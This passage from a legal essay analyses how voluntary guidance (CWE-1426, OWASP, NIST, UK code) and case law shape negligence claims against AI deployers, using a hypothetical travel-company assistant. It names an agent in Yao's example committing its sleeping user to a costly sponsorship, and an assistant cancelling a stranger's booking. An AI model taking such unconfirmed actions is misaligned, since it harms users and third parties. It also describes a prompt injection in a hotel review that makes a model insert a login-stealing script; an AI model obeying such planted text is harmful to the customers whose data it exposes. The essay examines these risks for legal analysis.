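All of this is voluntary, and the policy effort behind it has slowed somewhat. Two of the officials who led CISA's secure-by-design work, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left in the spring of 2025. That June, an executive order cancelled a plan to make federal software suppliers submit machine-readable proof of secure development for CISA to validate. CISA still promotes MITRE's catalogue, and in December 2025 it released the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* with an institute that MITRE operates. The list does not include CWE-1426.

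The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards for the US government, addresses false output more directly in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). The profile is a companion to NIST's general framework for managing AI risk and covers both developers and deployers. It lists twelve risks, including "confabulation", NIST's name for false content that a model states with confidence. NIST suggests that organisations assess the accuracy of output by "comparing it to a set of known ground truth data", and that they review and verify the sources and citations in outputs before launch and during later monitoring. For the travel company this would mean asking the assistant a few hundred refund questions with known answers, then continuing to sample its replies. NIST calls these "suggested actions" and accepts that not every one suits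 every organisation. It does not suggest checking each answer before the customer sees it.

NIST's older and stricter control, SI-15 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), calls on an organisation to validate output from programs it chooses "to ensure that the information is consistent with the expected content". Federal agencies must use this catalogue, but NIST left SI-15 out of the standard sets of controls that agencies start from, so each agency decides whether it needs SI-15. "Expected content" raises the same problem as "intended policy" in CWE-1426, because someone at the organisation has to decide what to expect.

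NIST has so far done more to prepare guidance on agents than to issue it. In August 2025 it proposed adapting that catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and groups of agents. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how developers and deployers should secure agents. That request shows that the government considers the danger real, which helps a plaintiff argue that the harm was foreseeable, but it also suggests that the necessary precautions were not yet settled.

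### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* in January 2025. It separates "Developers", who create or adapt a model or system, from "System Operators", who embed one in their own infrastructure. A travel company that builds its own assistant would be both. The code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for what a company must do to comply and "should" for recommendations.

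The code's clearest provision on output for deployers is that System Operators "should" analyse their logs "to ensure that AI models continue to produce desired outputs" and to detect anomalies and security breaches. Keeping the logs is mandatory ("shall"). A company that records every conversation but never reads any can therefore still comply with the code, though it would be ignoring a recommendation. The code also recommends that Developers design systems so that people can easily assess the outputs they are responsible for, and it requires technical measures to support human oversight where a company relies on that oversight to control a risk.

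ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The standard's provisions on output are much the same as the code's, but a claimant can cite it with somewhat more authority because national standards bodies across Europe voted on the text. Compliance is still voluntary unless a contract or a law requires it.

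All the guidance in the table is voluntary for ordinary private companies. The documents differ mainly in whom they address and how they treat false answers.

| Document | Addressed to | What it asks for on output | Force | Covers a false answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-1426 | Companies that build products on a model | Validation against the intended security, content or privacy policy | Catalogue entry, "Discouraged" for classifying vulnerabilities | Only if the company's policy covers accuracy |
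| OWASP, Improper Output Handling | Builders of LLM applications | Validation and encoding before other software receives the output | Community advice | No |
| OWASP, Misinformation | Builders of LLM applications and their security teams | Grounding in trusted sources, and verification of claims | Community advice | Yes |
| CISA, secure-by-design paper | Software manufacturers, including AI makers | Nothing specific | Government advice | No |
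| CISA and UK, secure AI guidelines | Companies that build AI systems, often on another firm's model | Measurement of outputs to notice changes that affect security | Government advice | Hardly |
| NIST, generative AI profile | Developers and deployers | Comparison with known correct data, and verification of sources | Suggested actions | Yes, through testing and monitoring |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Developers and system operators | Analysis of logs for "desired outputs" | Voluntary code and standard | Partly, after the event |

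### A script and a refund rule

Suppose a customer asks the travel company's assistant to summarise the reviews of a hotel. An attacker has posted a review with a hidden instruction, and the model follows it by adding a short script to its summary. The company's web page inserts the summary unchanged, so the customer's browser runs the script, which sends her login details to the attacker. He then uses them to copy the passport information from her account. Programmers call this cross-site scripting, and it was a familiar problem long before language models existed.

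The usual precaution is to encode the answer, so that the browser displays characters such as angle brackets as plain text. The customer would then have seen some odd-looking code in the summary, but the script would not have run. OWASP recommends this step in its entry on improper output handling. The script also falls within CWE-1426, since stealing logins would violate any company's security policy. MITRE even encodes a chatbot's reply in the sample code for its entry on prompt injection, which is a different weakness. Cross-site scripting came first in the Top 25 that CISA released in 2025, and in a 2024 alert CISA and the FBI called such flaws "preventable". Few defendants could therefore argue that the danger was obscure or that nobody had published a remedy.

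Encoding would not have helped the customer with the $800 ticket, because it would still have displayed the false refund rule. Nothing in OWASP's entry on improper output handling applies to that error, and CWE-1426 applies only if the company had a content policy that the answer broke. The UK code might have led an employee to find the mistake in the logs weeks later, in time to help other customers but not her. She would do better to cite OWASP's entry on misinformation, NIST's advice on testing against known answers, and a paper on public chatbots in which MITRE (2024) warned that outputs are "hard for deployers to predict" and sometimes inaccurate.

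Even these would not fully make her case. Grounding an answer in a source makes errors less likely but does not test the finished answer, and the chatbot Moffatt used linked to the page that contradicted it. No document in the table sets a limit on false answers or specifies what share of conversations a company should review. None requires an ordinary commercial deployer to verify a routine answer before a customer reads it.

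The stranger whose seat the assistant cancelled is better off on this point, although his claim has the weaker duty of care. The reservation system accepted the command without checking whether the booking belonged to the customer in the chat, which MITRE lists as missing authorisation (CWE-862). This weakness class is much older than generative AI, has none of the caveats attached to CWE-1426, and ranked fourth in the 2025 Top 25. MITRE observes that many reported AI vulnerabilities are common software weaknesses of this sort. A claimant's lawyer should therefore look for an older entry that fits before relying on CWE-1426.

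## How guidance and industry practice set the legal standard of care

A document with no legal force can still help a court decide what reasonable care required of a company. A claimant may use it to show that the company should have known of the danger, that other companies guard against it, or that the company had adopted the precaution as its own rule. The judge or jury weighs it with the rest of the evidence. By contrast, violating a statute can settle the question of breach in most American states, and claimants against AI companies have begun looking for statutes they can use this way.

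### Knowledge of the danger

In *Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984), shipyard workers had lost their hearing over several decades. The English judge did not blame the employers for the early years, when the whole industry treated deafness as part of the job. He held them negligent from 1963, when the Ministry of Labour published a pamphlet called *Noise and the Worker*. The pamphlet was not legally binding, but after its publication a careful employer would have known about the danger and the ear protection that reduced it.

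MITRE's entry on unvalidated output could have a similar effect from July 2024, when it appeared. A travel company would have a weak defense if it said it had never heard of MITRE, because the standard of care is objective. Choi would expect every AI modeller to know what a prudent modeller knows, so ignorance of a common technique would be no excuse, though nobody would have to adopt cutting-edge research. A travel company does not build models, but it hires engineers to connect one to its booking system, and a court would probably ask what those engineers should have known.

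Guidance can also protect a defendant. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), textile workers sued over hearing damage from noise below 90 decibels, the limit in a 1972 government code of practice. The UK Supreme Court held that an ordinary employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s, but that two large companies, which knew more about the risk, should have acted sooner. A British deployer that reads its logs, as the government's AI code recommends, could cite this case to argue that it did not also have to check each answer in advance. The argument would be weaker for a company with its own AI security team.

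CWE-1426 is therefore good evidence that a deployer should have foreseen stolen logins and leaked data. For a false refund rule, OWASP's entry on misinformation is better evidence, and CISA's secure-by-design paper adds little. But Och expects courts to ask whether the company took proportionate steps against a risk it should have anticipated, so the claimant still needs evidence of what steps would have been proportionate.

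### Custom, and the tugs without radios

One source of such evidence is what other companies do. The leading American case on custom, *The T. J. Hooper*, began in March 1928, when the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York, each towing three coal barges. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, around midnight on 8 March (Hand, 1932). By noon the next day they were in a gale, and each tug lost its last barge off New Jersey. The owners of the coal and the barges sued.

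Weather reports from a radio station at Arlington had helped persuade the masters of other tows to shelter at the breakwater. The owner of the two tugs had not supplied them with radio receivers, and the crews' private sets did not work. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy, meaning unfit for the voyage, because they lacked working receivers, and their owner appealed.

Judge Learned Hand, writing for the federal appeals court in New York, found that a tug owner could buy an adequate radio receiver at small cost, and that it was reasonably reliable if someone looked after it. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with sets, and the rest relied on their crews, if they relied on anyone. This industry practice did not excuse the owner, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device, and the courts decide what care requires. With working sets, the tugs would have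 received a forecast of stronger winds, and the court upheld the finding against them.

Hand could have decided the case without his famous remark about lagging trades. In the abridged text of the opinion in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, he says there was "no custom at all as to receiving sets", since some tugs had them and some did not. He thought a court could then simply say that the careful owners were right and the others "too slack". This narrower point is more useful in a claim against deployers, because their practice is also mixed.

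Some American courts once treated industry custom as conclusive proof of care, while others refused to hear evidence of it. *What Does Law Have to Do With It?* (Kritchevsky, 2018) describes the rule that replaced both views, now in section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Following custom is evidence of reasonable care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence, but neither is conclusive. Departure often carries more weight than compliance, because it suggests that a safer method was practicable and that a finding of negligence would not force the whole trade to change. The defendant can still argue that it dealt with the risk differently. For example, a travel company that never checks its assistant's answers against its refund page might show that the assistant can only paste in passages from that page.

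Following industry practice is a weaker defense when the victim had no dealings with the industry, because companies have less commercial reason to protect people who are not their customers. If the travel company argues that its competitors don't validate booking commands either, that argument would count for less against the stranger whose seat it cancelled than against a customer.

In a 2008 opinion by Judge Katzmann, the same appeals court upheld a finding of negligence against New York City over a Staten Island ferry that hit a maintenance pier in October 2003, killing eleven people. The pilot had lost consciousness, and there was no second pilot in the pilothouse. The city had argued that its usual practice of allowing a single pilot met the standard of care as a matter of law. A deployer that lets an agent act with nothing in place to catch its mistakes runs a comparable risk, and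 could not defend itself merely by showing that it had always worked that way.

English judges take a similar approach outside the professions. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), the judge said an employer could normally follow a recognised practice, unless common sense or newer knowledge showed it to be clearly bad.

### What surveys show about checking

The McKinsey survey of about 1,500 respondents would give only partial support to a claimant trying to prove a custom of checking. About as many organisations had employees review all generative output before use as had them review very little. The deployer can argue that there is no settled custom to depart from. The claimant can answer, as Hand did, that if more than a quarter of organisations manage to review everything, the others could do more.

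The wording of the question limits both arguments. It asked about review by employees, so an organisation that relied on automated guardrails could appear to check very little. It also covered both live chat, which people can rarely review before release, and marketing drafts and internal memos, which they can. The University of Melbourne's figure for workers who rely on unevaluated output comes from a much larger survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It describes what individuals do, not what their employers require. In court, it would mainly be useful against a deployer that expected its staff or customers to catch errors, because it suggests that most people will not.

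Neither survey shows how many companies check a customer chatbot's answers against a source, which the customer with the $800 ticket needs to know. The customer whose login an attacker stole needs a survey less, because web developers have encoded untrusted text for many years and almost any of them could testify to that.

### How a voluntary standard reaches the jury

A lawyer cannot simply give jurors a copy of MITRE's catalogue. Kritchevsky explains that American rules of evidence long restricted the use of private safety codes in court, although such codes have existed since at least 1897, the date of the National Electrical Code. A 1965 law review article remarked that few attorneys were familiar with safety standards. Courts are now more receptive, and an expert witness typically introduces the standard after the judge has decided that the expert is qualified and uses reliable methods.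 In federal court, the expert may read passages to the jury from a publication that the judge accepts as a reliable authority, but the publication itself does not become an exhibit.

The defendant will then ask who wrote the standard and whether anyone follows it. The *Restatement (Third)* treats a private standard or a government agency's recommendation like a custom only to the extent that evidence shows it is equivalent to one. CWE-1426 is weak under this test because MITRE has reservations about the entry. An expert would do better to describe output encoding as ordinary practice and cite OWASP and CISA in support.

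If a deployer argues that its customers should have protected themselves, an expert can point to the principle in CISA's secure-by-design guidance that software makers should take responsibility for their customers' security. This principle is about who should act, but it does not prove that any particular check was necessary.

NIST's documents would help both sides. Its profile on generative AI supports an expert who says that the travel company should have tested its assistant against questions with known answers. But Choi notes that NIST's general AI framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment" and acknowledges a lack of consensus on how to measure AI risks. So the expert could not cite the framework for an acceptable rate of false answers. Mukherjee and Chang write in *Operational Agency* (2026) that a company's documented adherence to the framework could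 be powerful evidence in its defence.

Jurors may give guidance and industry practice as much or as little weight as they like. Under New York's standard jury instruction, a custom "may be considered some evidence of what constitutes reasonable conduct". In Missouri, a court may disregard evidence of custom even when nobody has challenged it, according to *Section 12.4 Industry Custom* (2017), a guide to the state's law of evidence. In England, a judge normally decides negligence claims without a jury and gives reasons, so a deployer can see which documents mattered and appeal if the judge misused them.

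### Why guidance cannot support negligence per se

With negligence per se, the claimant would not have to make most of this argument. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a person who breaks a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute was designed to prevent that type of accident and to protect people like the victim. The jury then decides only whether the defendant broke the statute and whether this caused the harm. Kritchevsky reports that a strong majority of states follow this rule, while about a dozen treat the violation only as some evidence of negligence. The rule usually covers regulations and local ordinances too. Ignorance of the law is not an excuse, and neither is the fact that everyone else in the trade broke it.

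CWE-1426 cannot qualify because MITRE, which maintains it, is a private body with no power to make law. Advice from CISA or NIST does not qualify either, because the doctrine does not cover a "mere recommendation", even from a government agency.

The first American case to use the phrase "negligence per se", *Simpson v. Hand* (1841), was about a custom. A ship had anchored at night in a busy river without the usual lights, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court called this negligence per se although no law required lights. Later courts confined the doctrine to enacted law, largely out of respect for legislatures. Kritchevsky complains that nobody has properly explained why experts' views on safety should count for less than a legislature's. She would treat most statutory violations as evidence for the jury to weigh, like departures from custom. This would reduce the effect of most statutes in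 negligence cases without strengthening CWE-1426.

English law has no equivalent rule. Breaking a statute can give the victim a separate claim for damages, but generally only if Parliament intended it to.

In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on 21 July 2026, a pastor is trying to apply negligence per se to a chatbot. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) summarises his complaint. He alleges that from June 2024 ChatGPT-4o diagnosed him with dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate, and drew up a recovery plan. He says it also repeatedly assured him that his dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious. In July 2025 he nearly died from a blood clot in his lungs, which his doctors attributed to the long immobility that resulted from the advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI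 claims* (2026) reports that he accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to safeguard people who ask for health advice.

His eight claims include breaches of California's licensing laws, which he combines with recent state rules on AI in health care. The court has consolidated the case with other suits over ChatGPT. ArentFox Schiff thinks the case may be the first to test whether negligence per se can apply to a chatbot's design and deployment. The theory was still untested when the firm wrote.

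It faces at least two difficulties. First, courts have been reluctant to treat the lack of a licence as proof of carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient said that treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor had left her paralysed. New York's highest court held that she had to prove that he lacked the skill or care of a qualified practitioner, because a missing licence does not injure anyone by itself. The second difficulty is timing. ArentFox Schiff advise companies to check section 4999.9 of California's Business and Professions Code, which is specifically about AI. It took effect in January 2026, some six months after Winters fell ill, so it can hardly have defined the care that OpenAI owed him in 2025. The state's older ban on unlicensed medical practice was already in force then.

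Even a complete victory for Winters would do little for the claim against an ordinary deployer. A licensing law forbids unlicensed people to give medical advice, however carefully they check it, and doesn't apply to a travel assistant. His evidence on foreseeability may help other claimants more. He relies on OpenAI's system card, a description of the model's risks in which OpenAI acknowledged the danger of "emotional overreliance" before his injury. Deployers that build on the model can also read that card.

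### A company's own rules

Suppose the travel company has an internal rule that staff must read one in twenty of the assistant's conversations each week, and nobody has done so for three months. The customer with the $800 ticket would want the jury to see that rule because it suggests the company knew the assistant made mistakes and thought it could afford to sample conversations. Och explains that claimants may use internal AI policies, and even public statements about best practice, to argue that a company set its own standard and then failed to meet it.

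A company's own rules may demand more care than the law does. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told the jury that it could treat Wal-Mart's employee manual as showing what the company regarded as ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong because the test is what a reasonable company would do. A company that asks more of its staff should not lose a lawsuit for that reason alone.

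American courts are divided on whether jurors should see such rules. According to Kritchevsky, the *Restatement (Third)* makes the answer depend on the circumstances of each case and gives two considerations. Showing the rule to the jury may be unfair to a company that was more cautious than it had to be, but the rule becomes more relevant if the claimant relied on it when choosing to do business with the company. The travel company's customer had never heard of the sampling rule. She would be in a stronger position if the website had advertised "answers checked against our official policies".

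CISA's secure-by-design work may matter most here. In 2024 it invited software makers to sign a voluntary, legally non-binding pledge whose goals included reducing entire classes of vulnerability across their products. Missing that goal would not by itself make a signatory negligent. But by signing, the company publicly stated that it considered the goal achievable, and a claimant's lawyer would bring that up. Och advises writing realistic policies, varying them with the level of risk, and keeping proof that staff follow them.

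### Standards that scholars propose for AI

Since none of the existing documents sets a firm standard, some scholars have proposed one. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, offers a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for companies that develop agents. It requires four features:

- The agent describes any high-risk action and obtains the user's confirmation before taking it. High-risk actions include those that are irreversible, affect third parties, or have serious financial or legal consequences.
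- The interface shows sources and uncertainty when someone might rely on a recommendation.
- The system periodically checks that the agent is still pursuing what the user asked for.
- Whoever controls the logging keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

In Yao's leading example, a man asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, which a confirmation step would have prevented.

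This standard is attractive because a court can check whether a product has these features by inspecting its code and logs, without judging the quality of a model's answers. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already have controls that can require approval for risky operations, so a claimant could argue that the precaution is practicable, much as the one careful towing line showed that tugs could carry radios. But a product can have a feature that doesn't work. If the travel assistant had asked its user to confirm the cancellation, he might have clicked "yes" without noticing that the booking reference was wrong. Yao concedes that users may grow used to confirmation requests, and that the standard still needs testing in experiments and against decided cases. The standard would also do little for the customer with the $800 ticket, unless the assistant had shown its uncertainty about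 the refund rule clearly enough to make her check.

Mukherjee and Chang focus on evidence that AI systems already produce. Many systems score outputs for risk or log a warning when an output may break a policy. If the logs show that the system repeatedly flagged a type of output and the company did nothing, a court could infer that the company should have foreseen the harm. Filters, human oversight and adversarial testing would be evidence of care. Mukherjee and Chang compare the logs to the radios in *The T.J. Hooper* and argue that a developer who ignores its system's warnings is arguably in a worse position than the tug owner, who had no means of receiving the weather warnings.

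The comparison is persuasive when the warnings are few and accurate. A weather forecast gave a tug master specific information he could act on, whereas a filter may flag thousands of harmless replies a day, and missing one that mattered is not obviously careless. Their approach could also favour a company that records nothing. Yao answers that a court should be able to hold missing or selective logs against the company that controlled them.

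Choi suggests that AI developers might be better suited to the customary care standard that American courts apply to doctors and lawyers. A developer would then be liable only for departing from an established practice, and could follow a respectable minority approach without being negligent. Choi reasons that the field is changing too fast for courts to identify a single reasonable method. Obviously unacceptable practices would still lead to liability, and Choi would like to see lists of them, like those for worst practices in cybersecurity. A mature version of CWE-1426 could be one entry on such a list.

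Extending the customary standard to deployers would be a mistake, at least for now. The standard makes sense where a profession trains and disciplines its members. Travel companies with chatbots belong to no such profession, and the surveys suggest that many organisations review very little. The standard would protect these companies simply because others also review little, a defence Hand rejected in the case of the tugs.

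### What would turn guidance into a binding standard

Claimants can already use guidance as evidence of a known danger, of custom and, through an expert, of a practicable precaution. The only thing they cannot use it for is negligence per se, and a legislature could change that by adopting existing guidance as law. Kritchevsky notes that courts apply negligence per se to private standards that a legislative body has ratified. For example, when a city adopts the National Electrical Code, a document written by private experts becomes law for the city's builders.

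CWE-1426 would be a poor choice for this treatment because a jury cannot easily apply a rule that lets each company set its own policy. OWASP's advice to encode output, or a requirement to check that a booking belongs to the logged-in customer, would be much easier to apply. A law on accuracy would be harder to write because someone would have to decide how many false answers are acceptable.

Custom could change sooner. If insurers and large corporate customers began to require output checks in their contracts, checking might become normal within a few years, and a deployer that skipped it would have to explain why to a jury.

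## How courts and regulators have treated known flaws and untested software

Regulators have penalised companies since the early 2000s for SQL injection flaws, which MITRE's catalogue lists as CWE-89. A claimant who relies on CWE-1426, a newer entry, can cite these penalties as the nearest precedent for treating a well-known type of software mistake as a legal fault.

Programs use a language called SQL to query databases. In an SQL injection attack, someone types SQL into an ordinary field, such as a search box, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own query, so the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the typed text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command.

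Passing on a model's output unchecked is a similar mistake, because the application trusts text it should treat as untrusted. That is how the script in the travel company's hotel summary ran in the customer's browser.

### The FTC's early cases

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, first pursued companies that had broken their own security promises. Guess, a clothing company, told online shoppers that it always stored their card details in encrypted form. In February 2002 a visitor to its website used SQL injection to read credit card numbers in plain text. The FTC accused Guess of deception because of the false promise, and the company settled in 2003. The FTC also complained that Guess had not taken reasonable measures against "commonly known" attacks. In a similar case against the pet shop chain Petco in 2004, it alleged that "simple, readily available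 defenses" would have blocked the attack.

In 2005 the FTC accused the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club of failing to secure card data, without relying on a broken promise to do so. It took the same approach in 2006 to CardSystems, which processed card payments for more than 119,000 small and mid-size merchants. Criminals had used card data stolen from its network to make several million dollars' worth of fraudulent purchases. In *CardSystems Solutions, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006), the FTC accused the company of an unfair practice, which is one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Among other failings, CardSystems had not adequately assessed whether its network was open to SQL injection, and had not adopted "simple, low-cost, and readily available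 defenses". In 2008 the FTC used almost the same words against the clothing company Life is good, and added that some of the defences were free.

In the CardSystems case, the FTC described SQL injection as a commonly known attack with cheap, readily available defences. That description covers most of what a negligence claimant must prove about breach, because a company should foresee a commonly known attack and has little excuse for leaving out such a defence. But the FTC listed six failings at CardSystems and called them unreasonable "taken together", so it never said that failing to defend against SQL injection was enough on its own.

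The FTC recommended OWASP's first list of web security risks, published by 2003, in a business fact sheet that it publicised with the Guess settlement. The list covered known flaws and was voluntary, and the FTC did not accuse Guess of ignoring it. The agency's view of known flaws did not come from MITRE's catalogue, whose first draft appeared in 2006.

### Wyndham's complaint about fair notice

All these companies settled without admitting that they broke the law. The first important court test involved the hotel group Wyndham. Hackers broke into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and took payment card details from more than 619,000 consumers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. They got in by guessing passwords and using administrator accounts, not by SQL injection. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it which security practices the law required.

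In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the company's argument that it lacked fair notice of the security the law required. The court read the ban on unfair practices as calling for a cost-benefit analysis, whose factors include the probability and size of the harm at a given level of security and the cost of improving that security. A company has fair notice if it can reasonably foresee that a court might find against it on that test. Businesses are not entitled to a rule precise enough to settle every close case.

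The court also gave some weight to documents that did not bind Wyndham. The FTC's 2007 guidebook on protecting personal information did not present any particular practice as legally required, but the judges thought it could have helped Wyndham see that its security might fall short. They also compared the complaint against Wyndham with the one against CardSystems, point by point, and found close parallels. They found the FTC's settlements less helpful, because companies settle without admitting liability and the terms mostly cover future conduct.

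A claimant could cite *Wyndham* to show that non-binding guidance can put a company on notice, but an OWASP list would carry less weight than a guidebook from the agency that enforces the statute. The court also did not decide whether Wyndham's security was unfair, and Wyndham settled a few months later.

In the Wyndham opinion, the judges stressed that the FTC had accused the company of having no firewall at all at critical points in its network, not of using weak firewalls. By the same reasoning, a deployer that lets every output through unchecked is much more exposed to liability than one whose guardrail sometimes fails.

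Regulators' orders can still be too vague to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), another federal appeals court set aside an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to build a reasonable security programme, because the order did not name any specific practice the laboratory had to stop. An order requiring the travel company to check its assistant's outputs "reasonably" might fail for the same reason. That would not help the company in a negligence case, where juries routinely apply a standard of reasonableness.

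### TalkTalk and the European fines

A well-known UK case involves TalkTalk, a telecoms company that bought the British business of a rival, Tiscali, in 2009. In October 2015 an attacker used SQL injection on three old Tiscali web pages to reach the personal data of 156,959 customers, including the bank details of 15,656. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, fined TalkTalk £400,000 in 2016, the ICO's largest fine at the time. TalkTalk reportedly paid £320,000 because it settled early.

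The ICO's *TalkTalk cyber attack* explains why the regulator was so severe. Security specialists had understood this type of attack for more than ten years, and "known defences exist". The outdated database software had a bug that let the attacker past its access restrictions, and a fix had been available for more than three and a half years. TalkTalk also missed two earlier SQL injection attacks that summer because it was not monitoring the pages. It had not dealt with pages that the ICO thought it should have known it owned. A deployer that has forgotten about an old chatbot on one of its websites could expect little sympathy either.

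Regulators still find SQL injection flaws. In 2026 Spain's data protection agency fined the sports retailer Décimas €120,000 after an SQL injection attack in April 2024 exposed the data of more than 330,000 customers. According to apd.cat's *Décimas did not detect the data leak of 330,000 clients* (2026), the agency considered the vulnerability avoidable. The company learned of the leak only when Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute told it that the data was already circulating online.

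In December 2025 the French regulator fined the software maker Nexpublica €1.7 million over a tool for social services that let users see other people's sensitive documents. According to SC Media, the company knew of the weaknesses from earlier audits. Failing to act on a warning about one's own product is worse than failing to read a public catalogue of known flaws. A deployer would face the same criticism if its tests had already revealed false or unsafe answers and it did nothing about them.

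### MOVEit and claims over stolen data

Unlike a regulator, a private claimant must also prove a duty of care and a loss that the flaw caused. The largest recent suit over SQL injection concerns MOVEit, a file-transfer program from Progress Software. In May 2023, before Progress had released a fix, a criminal gang used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit to steal data on tens of millions of people. Many of the victims had never dealt with Progress. They sued Progress and organisations that had handled their data, arguing that the defendants owed them a duty to take reasonable care of that data.

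A federal court in Massachusetts is handling the MOVEit suits together. On 31 July 2025 it ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss a test complaint. *Court Responds to Defendants' Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025), by the plaintiff-side law firm Hagens Berman, quotes the court's finding of a plausible claim that the "direct users" of MOVEit "breached their duty to take reasonable measures to safeguard Plaintiffs' data". The case then moved to discovery, in which each side must hand over its evidence, and the court has not found anyone negligent.

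The direct users are in a similar position to deployers, since they used another company's software in their own work. They could not have installed a fix that did not yet exist, so the plaintiffs will probably need to show some other lapse, such as keeping files on the server longer than necessary.

Progress, by contrast, can argue that it did not know of this particular vulnerability, and the plaintiffs can answer that programmers had known about SQL injection since the late 1990s. If a court accepts that answer, knowing about a class of weakness will be enough to make the harm foreseeable, which is also what a claimant citing CWE-1426 needs. CISA and the FBI also treated SQL injection as a well-known class of flaw in a March 2024 alert, which urged software makers to eliminate it and noted that others had called such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

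American claimants have also tried to use the federal ban on unfair practices, which the FTC enforces, to establish negligence per se. Private people cannot sue under the ban itself, but some judges have let them use it to prove breach of duty. Federal judges in Georgia allowed this after data breaches at Home Depot and Equifax. A federal judge in Ohio refused in a case against the restaurant chain Sonic, because the statute contains no objective standard for a jury to apply. That objection would be at least as strong against a claim that failing to check AI output is an unfair practice.

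English claimants have had less success in negligence. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), a customer sued an electronics retailer after attackers installed malware on its tills. The High Court struck out his negligence claim because data protection law already imposed duties on the company and distress alone is not damage in negligence. An English victim of the script attack on the travel company would therefore probably sue under data protection law.

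In these cases, the judges and regulators asked how well known the danger was and how easily the company could have removed it. None of the rulings appears to have relied on a CWE or OWASP entry, and there seems to be no reported judgment in either country that treats such an entry as setting the standard of care.

### Delta's case against CrowdStrike

Plaintiffs can also claim that a software company released something without testing it properly. On 19 July 2024 the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent customers a defective update to its Falcon security software, and more than 8 million Windows computers crashed. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights, estimated its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, and sued CrowdStrike in Georgia that October.

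Delta says that CrowdStrike released the update without even minimal testing or routine quality checks, and to everyone at once instead of in stages, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated IT systems and its refusal of help.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could try to prove CrowdStrike was grossly negligent, relying on Delta's allegation that testing the update "on one computer" would have revealed the error (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). She also let a computer trespass claim proceed but dismissed claims of fraud (Transportation Today, *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*).

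According to the aviation news service ch-aviation, CrowdStrike had argued that Delta could not bring these claims in tort under Georgia law, and that its subscription agreement allowed it to update Delta's computers. The economic loss rule often limits customers who have a contract, as Delta does, to contract claims. The contract is probably also why Delta alleges gross negligence. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects a contractual cap to limit any damages to single-digit millions, but Georgia courts generally do not let such clauses protect a company from its own gross negligence, which state law defines as a lack of even slight care. Businesses that buy AI tools under similar contracts may also have to prove gross negligence.

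The May 2025 ruling sent the case towards discovery and trial. For that ruling, the court assumed that Delta's allegations were true, and no court appears to have decided since then whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent.

According to Gizmodo, CrowdStrike said the update file passed its validation checks "despite containing problematic content data". The dispute is therefore about whether one automated check was enough when a trial on a real machine would have been easy. A deployer that points to its guardrail as a defense can expect to be asked whether anyone had tested it.

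But a single test reveals much less about a chatbot. The faulty file crashed so many computers that testing it on a few would very probably have exposed the error. The travel company's chatbot might state the refund rule correctly ninety-nine times and invent one on the hundredth, so its engineers would need to ask many test questions and could still miss the error.

### DoNotPay and Rite Aid

The FTC has already faulted companies for failing to test what an AI system produces. DoNotPay sold a subscription service that it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) said that the company had never tested whether the service drafted documents and gave advice as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. In January 2025 the agency finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers. According to the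 FTC, the order also bars the company from claiming that its service can replace a professional unless it has evidence. DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

The DoNotPay case comes close to a finding that a deployer should have verified its model's content, but the charge was deception, because DoNotPay promised a lawyer's standard without evidence that it could meet it. The same reasoning would not reach a travel company unless it made claims about its assistant's accuracy, such as advertising "always accurate" answers without testing them.

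In 2023 the FTC brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC said that staff had followed, searched or accused customers whom the system had wrongly matched. It also said that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it and had no procedure for tracking false matches afterwards. The FTC called this an unfair practice, a claim that did not depend on Rite Aid having made a promise. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, and agreed not to use facial recognition for security purposes for five years.

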